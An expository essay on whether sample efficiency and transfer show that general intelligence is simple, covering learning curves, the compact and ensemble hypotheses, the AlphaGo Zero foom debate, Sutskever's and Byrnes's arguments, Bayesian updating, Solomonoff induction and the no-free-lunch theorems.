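# Sample efficiency and transfer as evidence about whether intelligence is simple

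## What do sample efficiency, transfer and "simple" mean?

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Transfer is the effect of learning one task on later learning or performance in another. Researchers study both for practical reasons, since data are often expensive, and as evidence in a dispute about what general intelligence consists of. Some people think it rests on a few compact principles, and that a mind or machine with those principles can master almost any subject. Others think it is a large stock of separate skills and pieces of knowledge. A child who learns an animal's name from one picture seems to bear on this dispute, as does a program that needs millions of games to play well. Which side such cases favour depends on what counts as data, when the counting starts, and what "simple" means.

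### Sample efficiency as a curve

A learning curve plots a learner's performance against the amount of data it has had. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as the error on unseen cases after training on n examples, averaged over many random draws of those examples. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who introduced learning curves in 1885, measured memorisation rather than performance on unseen cases. He counted how many repetitions a person needed to recite a list of nonsense syllables perfectly.

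Many measured curves roughly follow a power law with an offset: error = a·n^(−b) + c. The term c is the error that remains however much data the learner gets, while a and b fix how high the curve starts and how fast it falls. Take two invented learners, with b set to one half for both:

- Learner A: error = 0.5/√n + 0.20
- Learner B: error = 2/√n + 0.05

Solving each formula for n gives the number of examples each learner needs.

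| Target error | Learner A needs | Learner B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 | 64 |
| 25% | 100 | 100 |
| 21% | 2,500 | 157 |
| 10% | never gets there | 1,600 |

Learner A is more than twice as sample-efficient as learner B when the target is 30% error, but when the same learners are compared at a target of 21%, B is about sixteen times as sample-efficient as A.

Real curves cross in the same way. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, with decision trees, which split the data through a branching series of tests. The curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression ahead on small samples and the trees ahead on large ones. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), the image classifier DenseNet121 scores significantly higher than another classifier, MobileNetV2, after 24 training examples and significantly lower after 240.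 Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, found that about 14% of the curves in a large database significantly departed from the usual pattern of continual improvement with diminishing returns.

Work on language models often reduces the curve to one multiplier, which is how many times as much data the standard method would need to match the new one. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that its best recipe is 5.17 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe at 200 million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The multiplier depends heavily on where along the curve one measures it. In a reference curve from *q0* (2026), doubling the data from 100 million to 200 million tokens raises average accuracy from 38.6% to 51.7%, but doubling it from one billion to two billion raises accuracy only from 64.3% to 67.6%. A small gain in accuracy near the top of the curve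 therefore converts into a large multiplier.

Measured sample efficiency also depends on the baseline. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that a change of network design reduces the training tokens needed by about 30%, but notes that some published reductions of 29–50% from new training procedures shrank to at most 9% once other researchers tuned the baseline properly. The measure also depends on whether repeated text counts. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) counts every token a model consumes, including repeats, so ten passes over one text count the same as a single pass over a text ten times as long. Counting only distinct text would make the first learner look ten times as efficient, though both did the same amount of processing. This problem comes up constantly in comparisons between people and machines.

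### Priors and transfer

Here, a prior is whatever a learner brings to a task before seeing its data. It can come from inheritance, an engineer's design or earlier learning. Logistic regression has a strong built-in prior because it considers only weighted sums. When that assumption roughly fits the data, the method has little left to learn, which helps explain its early lead over decision trees. More data won't correct the assumption if it is wrong.

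Modern AI models acquire most of their priors in pre-training, which is training on a large, broad body of data before the task of interest. Fine-tuning is further training on data from a particular task, and it changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. With in-context learning, the user puts instructions or a few worked examples into the input, and the model adapts its answers to them without changing its weights.

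*Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) shows how to isolate the effect of a learned prior. Some models start with general-language pre-training and others start from scratch, and all of them then train on the same software-engineering text. Comparing them at equal amounts of that text shows how much data the prior saves, and comparing them at roughly equal computation shows how much computation it saves. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

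Transfer is positive when earlier learning helps and negative when it hurts. Near transfer is between tasks that share most of their content, such as programming in two dialects of the same language. Far transfer is between tasks with little visible in common, such as chess and arithmetic. The difference is one of degree, and there is no accepted unit for the distance between tasks. According to *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023), negative transfer occurs when an algorithm relies on similarities that do not exist. Similarly, a driver used to right-hand traffic may turn into the wrong lane in a country that drives on the left. Whether transfer is positive or negative can also vary between runs of the same experiment. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) adds a preliminary training stage before a language model's ordinary pre-training. Across three repeated runs, this stage sometimes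 helped in one run and hurt or made almost no difference in another.

To measure transfer, researchers compare a learner that has had earlier training with one that starts the target task from scratch. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey of agents that learn by trial and reward, lists several measures. "Jumpstart" is the trained learner's advantage before any practice on the target task. Time to threshold is how much less practice it needs to reach a chosen score, and asymptotic performance is the level at which learning settles. These measures can disagree, since a learner with a good jumpstart may settle at a lower final level. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that a low threshold tends to measure generalisation and a threshold near the optimum measures mastery. When learning curves cross, the choice of threshold can therefore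 change which learner looks better.

The survey of curricula also distinguishes two ways of counting training. "Weak transfer" counts only training on the target task, while "strong transfer" also counts the earlier training. Suppose a learner needs 1,000 examples to learn any task from scratch, but only 400 for each new task once it has learned task X. By the weak count, it saves 60% on each new task. The strong count includes the 1,000 examples used to learn X, so the total is higher after one new task (1,400 against 1,000), but lower from the second onward, and after ten it is 5,000 against 10,000. Both counts are legitimate, but claims that a system learns from a handful of examples nearly always use the weak one.

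### Four senses of "simple"

People who say that intelligence is simple may mean any of four things:

1. The learning method has a short description.
2. The learner is one method and not a collection of them.
3. Competence requires little learned content.
4. Learning and acting require little computation.

The usual formal measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. It applies both to a learning method and to the finished system the method produces, and the two values can differ greatly.

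Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* shows how much larger a trained model can be than the program that produces it. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote a single file of 200 lines of plain Python that trains and runs a GPT, the type of network behind current language models. He describes everything beyond it as "just efficiency". According to a summary in The Daily Compress (2026), the published script learns from 32,000 names and produces a model with 4,192 parameters, the learned numbers that include its weights. With larger settings and more text, essentially the same script could in principle produce a model with a trillion parameters. At two bytes each, those parameters would fill two terabytes, about two hundred million times the size of a ten-kilobyte script.

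Such a system is simple in the first sense, and its training procedure is simple in the second, but the system is far from simple in the third. A description that regenerates the weights has to include the training text and the random starting values as well as the training program, so the weights don't have low Kolmogorov complexity just because that program is short. The text makes up nearly all of the description's length, and much of the information in the finished model came from it.

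The fourth sense fails too. By the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a trillion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. Plain Python would need close to 200 billion years to do this, even at a generous ten million operations a second. The blog post *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) calls it remarkable that the core technology fits into 200 lines, but says this may be an oversimplification. The code and hardware that make such training feasible take far longer to describe than the script.

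Other systems are simple in some senses but not in others. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end has a short description, uses one method and needs no learned content beyond the rules, but no computer could finish the search. A phone with a calculator, a spell-checker and a route planner uses very little power, but it is a collection of separate programs.

### The compact and ensemble hypotheses

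The dispute is sharpest over the second sense. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses "compact" to mean non-composite. The compact hypothesis is that one non-composite method learns efficiently across the domains that matter in the real world. The method need not work in every mathematically possible domain, but it must be efficient, because even random search would eventually solve any finite search problem. The ensemble hypothesis is that general ability consists of many narrower methods and bodies of knowledge joined together, because non-composite methods are either far too slow or not general enough.

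Something can have a short description without being compact in the essay's sense. The essay's example is AIXI, an idealised agent built on Solomonoff induction, a rule that weighs every computable explanation of the data. AIXI's definition fits on a line or two, but the essay does not count it as compact, presumably because the formula ranges over infinitely many separate predictors.

The two hypotheses make different predictions about transfer. If the compact hypothesis is true, a learner that gets better at predicting in one domain should reliably get better in many others, including new ones, because it uses the same machinery in all of them. Under the ensemble hypothesis, improvement in one domain need not spread to others, and a learner gets good at a new subject by learning that subject. The essay leans towards the ensemble view, mainly on evidence about the human brain, and describes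 its conclusions as exploratory.

A commenter on the essay objected that the scheme leaves out a distinction within the ensemble view. A general learner could build specialised processes as it needs them, which differs both from a single process that handles every task unaided and from a fixed set of specialised processes. The essay's author replied that this was the kind of ensemble he had in mind. This version makes the two views' predictions much harder to tell apart, because an improvement to the part that builds specialists would help in every domain the learner meets afterwards, which looks like the transfer that the compact hypothesis predicts. The author answered that such an improvement mostly makes the next domain quicker to learn and does not raise accuracy in all the existing ones. An experiment could test this difference if it measured speed of learning and level of skill separately.

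The commenter also points out that even a learner with one process for everything must learn facts about particular configurations of chess pieces, and those facts are useless in Go. Poor transfer between the two games is therefore compatible with a compact learner. It may show only that the games have little content in common.

### Three findings that look alike

Reports that a system is "general" or "learns fast" may rest on any of three experiments, and these support different conclusions.

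In one, researchers retrain a single algorithm from scratch on many tasks. For example, it learns chess, then they erase its weights and it learns Go. Success is evidence that the method is general, so it bears on the first two senses of "simple". It cannot show that learning chess helps with Go, because nothing learned from chess carries over. It also doesn't show how much data each task took or how much the engineers adjusted the settings between tasks. If they adjusted them, they did part of the adaptation themselves.

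Another experiment tests transfer proper. It keeps what a system has learned and compares its performance on a new task with that of a control that starts fresh. If the earlier training helps, the system may have learned a widely applicable skill, which would favour the compact hypothesis, or an enormous store of facts that happens to overlap with the new task, which suits the ensemble hypothesis well. Varying the distance between the tasks helps to distinguish these explanations, since a store of facts should become less useful as the overlap shrinks.

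The remaining experiment gives a finished system an unfamiliar task and counts how many examples or attempts it needs. The AI researcher François Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on this kind of efficiency, with an allowance for priors and experience. The allowance is essential because a language model that masters an invented notation from three examples in its prompt has also used trillions of tokens in training, and a human adult who does the same draws on decades of experience and an evolved brain. The result describes the finished system, and we can learn from it about the method that produced the system only if we know what data or experience that method had already used and how closely any of it resembled the test.

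## Why would fast learning show that intelligence is simple?

### AlphaGo Zero and the 2017 exchange

One version of the argument dates from October 2017, when the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from random moves and learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. An earlier program, AlphaGo, had trained on millions of moves by human experts before beating a world champion. Silver and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero passed human level within days, after about five million games, and beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion by 100 games to 0.

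AlphaGo Zero's design was also simpler. AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions, and a look-ahead search drew on both. AlphaGo Zero had a single network. The network proposed moves, the search explored the promising ones, and training adjusted the network so that its proposals moved closer to the moves the search selected. Better proposals made the search stronger, so each round provided better training targets for the next.

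In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counted this as evidence for his side of a long-running dispute with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system suddenly outgrows the abilities of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that architecture, the basic design of a learner, mattered greatly, and that a better architecture explained much of the human advantage over chimpanzees. By his account, Hanson cared more about accumulated knowledge of particular fields and about specialised components, which many companies would build and sell to one another. Hanson attributed the human advantage to a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate knowledge through culture.

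Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero fitted Hanson's picture badly. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go theory, and the program was stronger than the versions that used it. DeepMind also hadn't needed a market of specialised suppliers, because it used published network designs, its parent company's chips and its own expertise. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human.

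AlphaGo Zero is simple in the first two senses, since it uses a single learning method with a short description. Its learned content isn't simple, because the finished network had picked up a great deal from five million games.

Whether AlphaGo Zero learned Go fast depends on whether we count days or games, and on whether we compare it with one player or with all of them. People spent centuries developing the game, while the program trained for three days, but it played about five million games in that time. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post estimated that a serious player who plays two games a day for 60 years plays about 44,000, so five million is more than a hundred lifetimes of play. The same commenter multiplied 44,000 by a guessed 120 million players in all of history, and concluded that the program was roughly a million times as efficient as human civilisation. Another commenter objected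 that counting games misses much of how people learn Go, because strong players also solve set problems and discuss positions with each other.

Hanson replied that computer science has long produced general tools with simple designs. Sorting algorithms order lists far better than people can, and linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data, makes superhuman predictions with little more than matrix inversion. These tools haven't brought computers close to human breadth. Programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool, and he doubted that it was the last one needed or even close to it. One capable program built on one simple tool is weak evidence either way. The best evidence about broad ability, in his view, is the complexity of systems that have it, which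 so far arguably means the human brain.

This reply is a strong objection to generalizing directly from Go to intelligence as a whole. The rules of Go are fully known, both players see the whole board, and a program can generate as much practice as it likes. A doctor or a diplomat has none of these advantages. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". He expected sceptics to argue instead that the wider world contains many facts that even a very fast learner could pick up only slowly. He asked anyone who relied on that claim to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

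Hanson's reply is weaker as an account of what happened within Go. Several of his readers pointed out that earlier game programs had captured the structure of a game through complicated combinations of parts, and that DeepMind had improved performance by removing parts. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) described a similar but fully generic algorithm, AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaZero defeated Stockfish, a conventional chess program, but differences in hardware complicate the comparison. A commenter who had doubted that the design would suit chess roughly estimated that AlphaZero's chips had 5,000 times the processing power available to Stockfish. If so, running Stockfish on equally powerful hardware might have produced a similar improvement.

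One of Hanson's readers proposed a better test than any single program, which was to see whether AI systems keep gaining ability over the long run without becoming more complex. About three years after the exchange, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, commented that much of what Yudkowsky had written also applied to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. They used a simple, off-the-shelf network design and a lot of computation, did many tasks without fine-tuning, and improved when OpenAI made them larger. This is some evidence of the trend the reader described. But the models had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they support the claim that a simple method can produce broad ability without being evidence of fast learning.

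### The argument from mathematics and programming

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, argues instead from how people learn. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he starts from the premise that current models generalise far worse than people do. He imagines two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

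He accepts that evolution may explain some fast learning. Sight, hearing and movement mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, so a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours may be relying on an excellent inherited visual system. Mathematics and programming are different because they are so recent. The argument then runs as follows:

1. People learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably.
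2. Evolution had no time to give them inherited knowledge of these subjects.
3. Something general must therefore make people good at learning.
4. That general thing is a fundamental learning principle and not a complicated prior.

Sutskever concludes that people may simply have "better machine learning, period". When Patel remarked that models already surpass the average person at mathematics and coding, Sutskever replied that his claim was about how well people learn, not the level they reach. He adds that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could make the principle harder to reproduce. He declined to say what he thinks the principle is.

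There are two replies to the move from step 2 to step 3. One is that mathematics and programming are not arbitrary new domains, since people built them and kept the versions that people could learn. Programming languages use words and nested blocks because binary instructions are hard to read, and teachers order arithmetic to suit children. So students learn quickly partly because earlier generations fitted the subject to them. But this reply applies more to notation and teaching than to the content itself. Nobody chose which numbers are prime, and a student who proves something new about them has learned something that no teacher shaped.

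The other reply is that new subjects draw on old abilities. Someone who writes a program uses language, keeps track of objects, plans a sequence of steps and imagines what each one will do. Evolution may have prepared people for all of these without preparing them for programming. Students also bring years of childhood learning and schooling, so the hours they spend on the new subject understate how much learning they needed.

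Sutskever's own account allows for inherited help. He suggests that people can correct themselves without a teacher because they have a robust sense of how well they are doing, as a learner driver does from the first minutes at the wheel. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the counterpart is the value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. He thinks evolution may have built part of the human version into our emotions, and that emotions work in a modern world because they are relatively simple. This inherited part would be a prior, though a small one that applies to almost everything a person does.

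Culture may also explain fast learning. A commenter on *Is general intelligence simple*, another title of the LessWrong essay that set out the compact and ensemble hypotheses, asked how an ensemble could ever learn anything new. The commenter suggested that people might develop each new skill slowly, over many years, and then pass it on through language. A student could then learn in an afternoon a method that mathematicians took centuries to find. One of Yudkowsky's readers made a related point, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. In that reader's summary, three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of IQ-like tests and outperform them only in social learning.

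Even so, a lesson helps only a learner who can use it. Yudkowsky had already made this point against Hanson, arguing that people rely on their cognitive architecture to absorb one another's knowledge. Culture therefore explains why individuals needn't rediscover algebra, but it doesn't explain what enables them to understand it when it is taught.

Step 4 needs separate support. Even if people have something general that helps them learn almost anything, it could have many parts. A reader in the 2017 exchange compared the brain to a toolbox. A carpenter builds both wardrobes and chests of drawers with different combinations of the same saws, drills and screwdrivers, without a special tool for either. A similar collection of abilities would let people learn subjects that didn't exist during human evolution, as Sutskever observes they do. His argument gives a good reason to reject a separate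 inherited module for calculus or Python, but much less reason to prefer one learning principle to a few dozen widely useful abilities.

### Byrnes and Bouchard on the gap

If people learn much faster than machines, machines lack something. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks they lack an algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models don't have. Eight billion people share essentially one brain design, he writes, and a person who wants to do industrial design, or to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control, can work out how without anyone redesigning the brain first. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can carry out ambitious projects without human help, to work the same way.

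Byrnes's forecasts assume that intelligence is simple in several senses. He guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, and that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive version from one that far exceeds people. In the AI 2027 scenario, which assumes a path through language models, the same advance takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away. His argument that the core of intelligence is simple relies mainly on the cortex and the size of the genome. He bases his low estimate of the computation needed mostly on guesses about what the brain computes, and he has said that sample efficiency is a lesser consideration.

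One objection is that if such an algorithm existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes answers that simple ideas can be hard to find. Wheels on suitcases came late, and many mathematical proofs look elegant only after someone has spent years on them. But a commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* noticed that this answer makes his low estimate of research time harder to defend. Modern language models arguably have a simple core too, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet they took many years of research to develop. The commenter added that the brain looks far more complex than a language model.

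Another objection is that natural selection improves organisms in small steps, so it probably assembled the brain's algorithm from many innovations, each useful by itself. That sounds more like an ensemble than a single core. But the person who raised this objection also acknowledged that one of the innovations may have contributed most of the benefit.

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Byrnes that current systems learn too slowly but draws a different lesson. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) defines general intelligence partly by learning speed, so a large set of skills acquired inefficiently doesn't qualify. Bouchard's example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after far more play than a person could fit into a lifetime. Human opponents keep changing their tactics,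 and some leading players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the few players at the top faced it repeatedly and learned to beat it. In Bouchard's view, having a skill means being able to adapt it when circumstances change, which a slow learner can't do. Larger training runs won't help where records barely exist, as with psychotherapy sessions or private business negotiations.

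Bouchard therefore puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) lists data efficiency and generalisation among six basic problems, alongside hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video and reliability. Bouchard declines to guess whether AGI is 30 years away or 120, since nobody can predict when basic research will succeed. This fits poorly with the extreme confidence about 2032, because if we can't predict when someone will solve a problem, we can't easily rule out an early solution, especially a simple one of the kind Byrnes has in mind.

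The learning gap alone can't settle their disagreement. It may show that an ingredient is missing, but it doesn't show whether that ingredient is one idea or several, or how long it will take to find. Byrnes has described his reading of the gap and Bouchard's as "very compatible", even though they disagree strongly on other questions.

An essay posted on LessWrong in 2026 argues that the gap in sample efficiency between people and machines is no reason to expect AGI on a consumer graphics card, or to think that current methods lack a major ingredient. It disputes the size of the gap, arguing that the most striking comparisons set people with long experience against machines that start from nothing, and that differences in size and sensory input also explain part of the gap. In the essay's view, the rest calls for familiar techniques, such as replaying old experience, training on artificial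 data, and learning a world model, a model of how the environment responds to actions, so that a system can practise in imagination. Most of these techniques save data by using more computation.

This conclusion is largely compatible with intelligence being simple to describe. The essay allows that the core of intelligence may be simple and that the code to train an AGI might fit in a few hundred lines. But it estimates that the training would require at least a thousand times the computing capacity of the best consumer graphics card.

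Byrnes replied that his argument had never depended on an unfair comparison between teenagers and self-driving cars. He said that no known general learning algorithm would drive as well as a person even if engineers gave it the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience, including virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving. If one could, he argued, companies would have done this long ago. The essay's author put the chance at about 60% that a much larger version of an existing game-playing method could learn to drive at human level from around two years of varied driving experience. The author also agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, and suspected that the model would be too large for a car's computer. No one has run either experiment. That companies haven't done what Byrnes described is some evidence for his view, but cost and hardware limits could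 also explain it.

### How far fast learning should change an opinion

With Bayes' rule, we can measure how much an observation supports one hypothesis over another by dividing its probability under the first by its probability under the second. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose a learner masters an unfamiliar subject quickly, and the probability of this is 0.8 if the compact hypothesis is true and 0.2 if the ensemble hypothesis is true. The observation then multiplies the odds in favour of compactness by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Now suppose we discover that the learner had broad earlier training. An ensemble with many skills will often have something that fits the new subject, so the probability of fast learning under the ensemble hypothesis rises, say to 0.6. If the probability under the compact hypothesis stays at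 0.8, the observation multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3.

| Belief in the compact hypothesis beforehand | After fast learning, ratio 4 | After fast learning, ratio 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 80% | 57% |
| 80% | 94% | 84% |

Someone who began undecided would become fairly confident with the higher ratio but stay close to undecided with the lower one. By appealing to mathematics and programming, Sutskever in effect tries to keep the ratio high, since earlier preparation should have helped little in those subjects. The replies about older abilities, schooling and human-made subjects all lower it.

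If the same schooling and command of language help a person learn ten subjects quickly, the later successes add little to the first. So it would also be a mistake to multiply the odds by four for each subject, which would change them by a factor of about a million.

Slow learning must also count as evidence. In the first version of the example, slow learning has a probability of 0.2 under the compact hypothesis and 0.8 under the ensemble one, so observing it divides the odds of compactness by four. After broad earlier training, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, so observing it divides the odds by two. For a broadly trained learner, slow learning is stronger evidence against compactness than fast learning is for it.

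This matters because people have cited both fast-learning and slow-learning machines as evidence that intelligence is simple. Yudkowsky cited a program that surpassed human players at Go in three days. Sutskever and Byrnes argue that machines learn worse than people because they lack a fundamental principle. These arguments can be consistent. In the first, a simple program's success suggests that simple methods can achieve a lot. In the second, the evidence for simplicity is how fast humans learn, and the slowness of machines only shows that engineers haven't found the human method. But nobody can raise their confidence in the compact hypothesis both when a given machine learns fast and when it learns slowly. In the first version of the example, someone who starts at 50% gives fast learning an even chance, and ends at 80% if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Those two results average to 50%,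 as they must.

Anyone who treats fast learning as evidence that intelligence is simple should therefore say in advance which result would count against that view. Byrnes has partly done this by predicting that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. If one did, his claim that they lack the core of intelligence would be wrong, but someone who thinks intelligence is simple could still say that language models had the simple core all along.

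Varying the overlap between old and new tasks, as described earlier, gives a more direct test, provided the new subject is orderly enough to learn. The results would count against the compact hypothesis if learning slowed steadily as the overlap shrank, until a broadly trained learner did no better than one starting from scratch, and if engineers could restore the speed only by adding components made for each subject.

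## What can a simple general learner do in theory?

Both sides of the dispute make assumptions about what a short, general learning method could achieve, a question mathematicians have studied directly. One method is easy to define and learns any pattern a computer could produce, but no computer can run it. Mathematicians have also proved results about how far any method a computer can run must fall short.

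### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the method in the early 1960s. Solomonoff induction, the basis of the idealised agent AIXI, treats all data as a string of 0s and 1s and predicts the next bit as follows:

1. Give every possible program a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight.
2. Discard every program whose output disagrees with the data so far.
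3. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that continue with a 0, and do the same for those that continue with a 1. Each total, as a share of the whole, is the probability of that bit.

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) specifies a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1.

An invented version with only three programs shows how this works.

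| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 00000000… |
| B | 4 bits | 1/16 | 01010101… |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | 00010001… |

Suppose program C generates the data. All three programs start with 0, so the first prediction is certain and correct. For the second bit, A and C predict 0 with a combined weight of 9/64 and B predicts 1 with a weight of 4/64, so the mixture gives 0 a probability of 9/13, or 69%. The bit is 0, which rules out B. A and C agree on the third bit. On the fourth, A predicts 0 and C predicts 1. A has eight times the weight of C, so the mixture gives the correct answer a probability of only 1/9. The fourth bit rules out A, and the mixture makes no more errors.

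The probabilities that the mixture gave to the correct bits multiply to 1 × 9/13 × 1 × 1/9 = 1/13, which is C's share of the total weight at the start. In general, the product can't fall below the true program's starting weight, because that program never makes a mistake and so never drops out. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this property dominance and derives the method's guarantees from it. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, the product can't fall below 2^(−1000), so the mixture can give the correct bit a probability of 50% or less at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence is. According to *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026), the probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong bits over an infinite sequence add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, where k is the true program's length in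 bits. For 1,000 bits, that is about 693 plus the constant.

Many real sources are partly random. Nobody can predict every toss of a biased coin, so the best a learner can do is find the true probabilities. Let μ be the source and K(μ) the Kolmogorov complexity, in bits, of the rule that sets its probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the predicted and the true probability of a 1, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over an infinite run of data, satisfies

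total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) ln 2 / 2.

For a source of 1,000 bits, this is 1,000 × 0.693 / 2, or about 347. Some authors give twice this figure because they count the errors on 0 and 1 separately.

A predictor that was always wrong by 0.1 would add 0.01 to the total squared error with each bit and reach the limit of 347 after about 34,700 bits. Since the total is finite, the errors must eventually shrink towards zero. But the bound doesn't determine when the errors occur, so it is a weaker guarantee than a learning curve that falls steadily from the start.

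*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes Solomonoff's bound as the key justification for using his method on long sequences of low complexity. Low complexity matters because the bound grows with the number of bits needed to describe the source. If a source takes a billion bits to describe, the bound is about 347 million, and even this ideal learner may need a great deal of data. If the learner already knows all but 100 bits of the description, the bound drops to about 35. A simple method that learns slowly when there is much to know can therefore learn quickly once earlier learning has supplied most of it.

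The guarantee is also weaker when only part of the data follows a rule. In 00 11 00 00 11, each bit appears twice, so every second bit is predictable even if the others follow no rule. The error on the predictable bits still tends to zero, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov report a bound on the total squared error that grows exponentially with the length of the rule. They obtain a much smaller, polynomial bound for rules that work like a classifier and run within a fixed time limit.

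### Incomputability and the choice of machine

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. It requires knowing whether a program will eventually output the next bit or run forever without doing so, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide such questions in every case. Practical methods approximate Solomonoff induction. One, minimum description length, selects the explanation that compresses the data best. Shane Legg notes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), discussed below, that such approximations use data much less efficiently than Solomonoff induction itself. Other researchers train neural networks on data from random programs. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which studies the robustness of learned universal predictors, uses Solomonoff's cumulative squared error as its main measure.

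The method also depends on the choice of reference machine, which is in effect the language the programs are written in. A pattern that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translator program, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to K. If the translator takes 500 bits, a 1,000-bit source becomes one of at most 1,500 bits, and the bound rises from 347 to 520. This penalty doesn't grow with more data. But translators can be any length, so a strange enough machine can make the penalty arbitrarily large.

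*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a "natural" machine, on which a string of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine, on which the opposite is true. After the same run of zeros, the two machines can lead to different predictions. Defenders of the method point out that the disagreement disappears in the limit as data accumulate, but sample efficiency concerns what a learner does with little data, when the choice of machine matters most.

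One proposal is to agree on a minimal machine and count everything else a learner knows as a separate input. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the choice of machine then matters little and that the effect of prior knowledge appears explicitly in the bounds. This would make claims about different learners easier to compare. However, agreeing on a machine does not ensure that the world's regularities have short descriptions on it.

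For agents that act, the choice of machine can do lasting harm. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine changes a predictor's number of errors only by a constant, but that AIXI can have no such guarantee. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, while an agent that wrongly expects disaster from an action may never try it and so never discover the mistake. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes a failed attempt to find a natural machine by measuring how easily machines can simulate one another. Another idea is to require short translators to and from a reference machine, but someone still has to choose that machine.

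Solomonoff's formula is short, then, but anyone who uses it must also choose a machine, and that choice acts as a prior.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, are the best-known argument against general learners. They show that if we give every possible problem equal weight, all learners have the same average success on cases they haven't seen.

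Suppose a learner sees the labels of two objects and has to predict the label of a third. Each label is 0 or 1, so there are eight possible worlds. One learner, Same, predicts that the third label will match the second. Another, Opposite, predicts that it will differ.

| Labels seen | Possible worlds | Same is right in | Opposite is right in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 |
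| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |

Each learner is right in four of the eight worlds. Any other rule would do equally well, because whatever the learner has seen, one of the two remaining worlds has a 0 next and the other has a 1.

The result depends on weighting all worlds equally. If the orderly worlds 000 and 111 each have probability 1/4 and the other six each have 1/12, Same is right two-thirds of the time and Opposite one-third. Solomonoff induction doesn't violate the theorem, because it also gives orderly worlds more weight.

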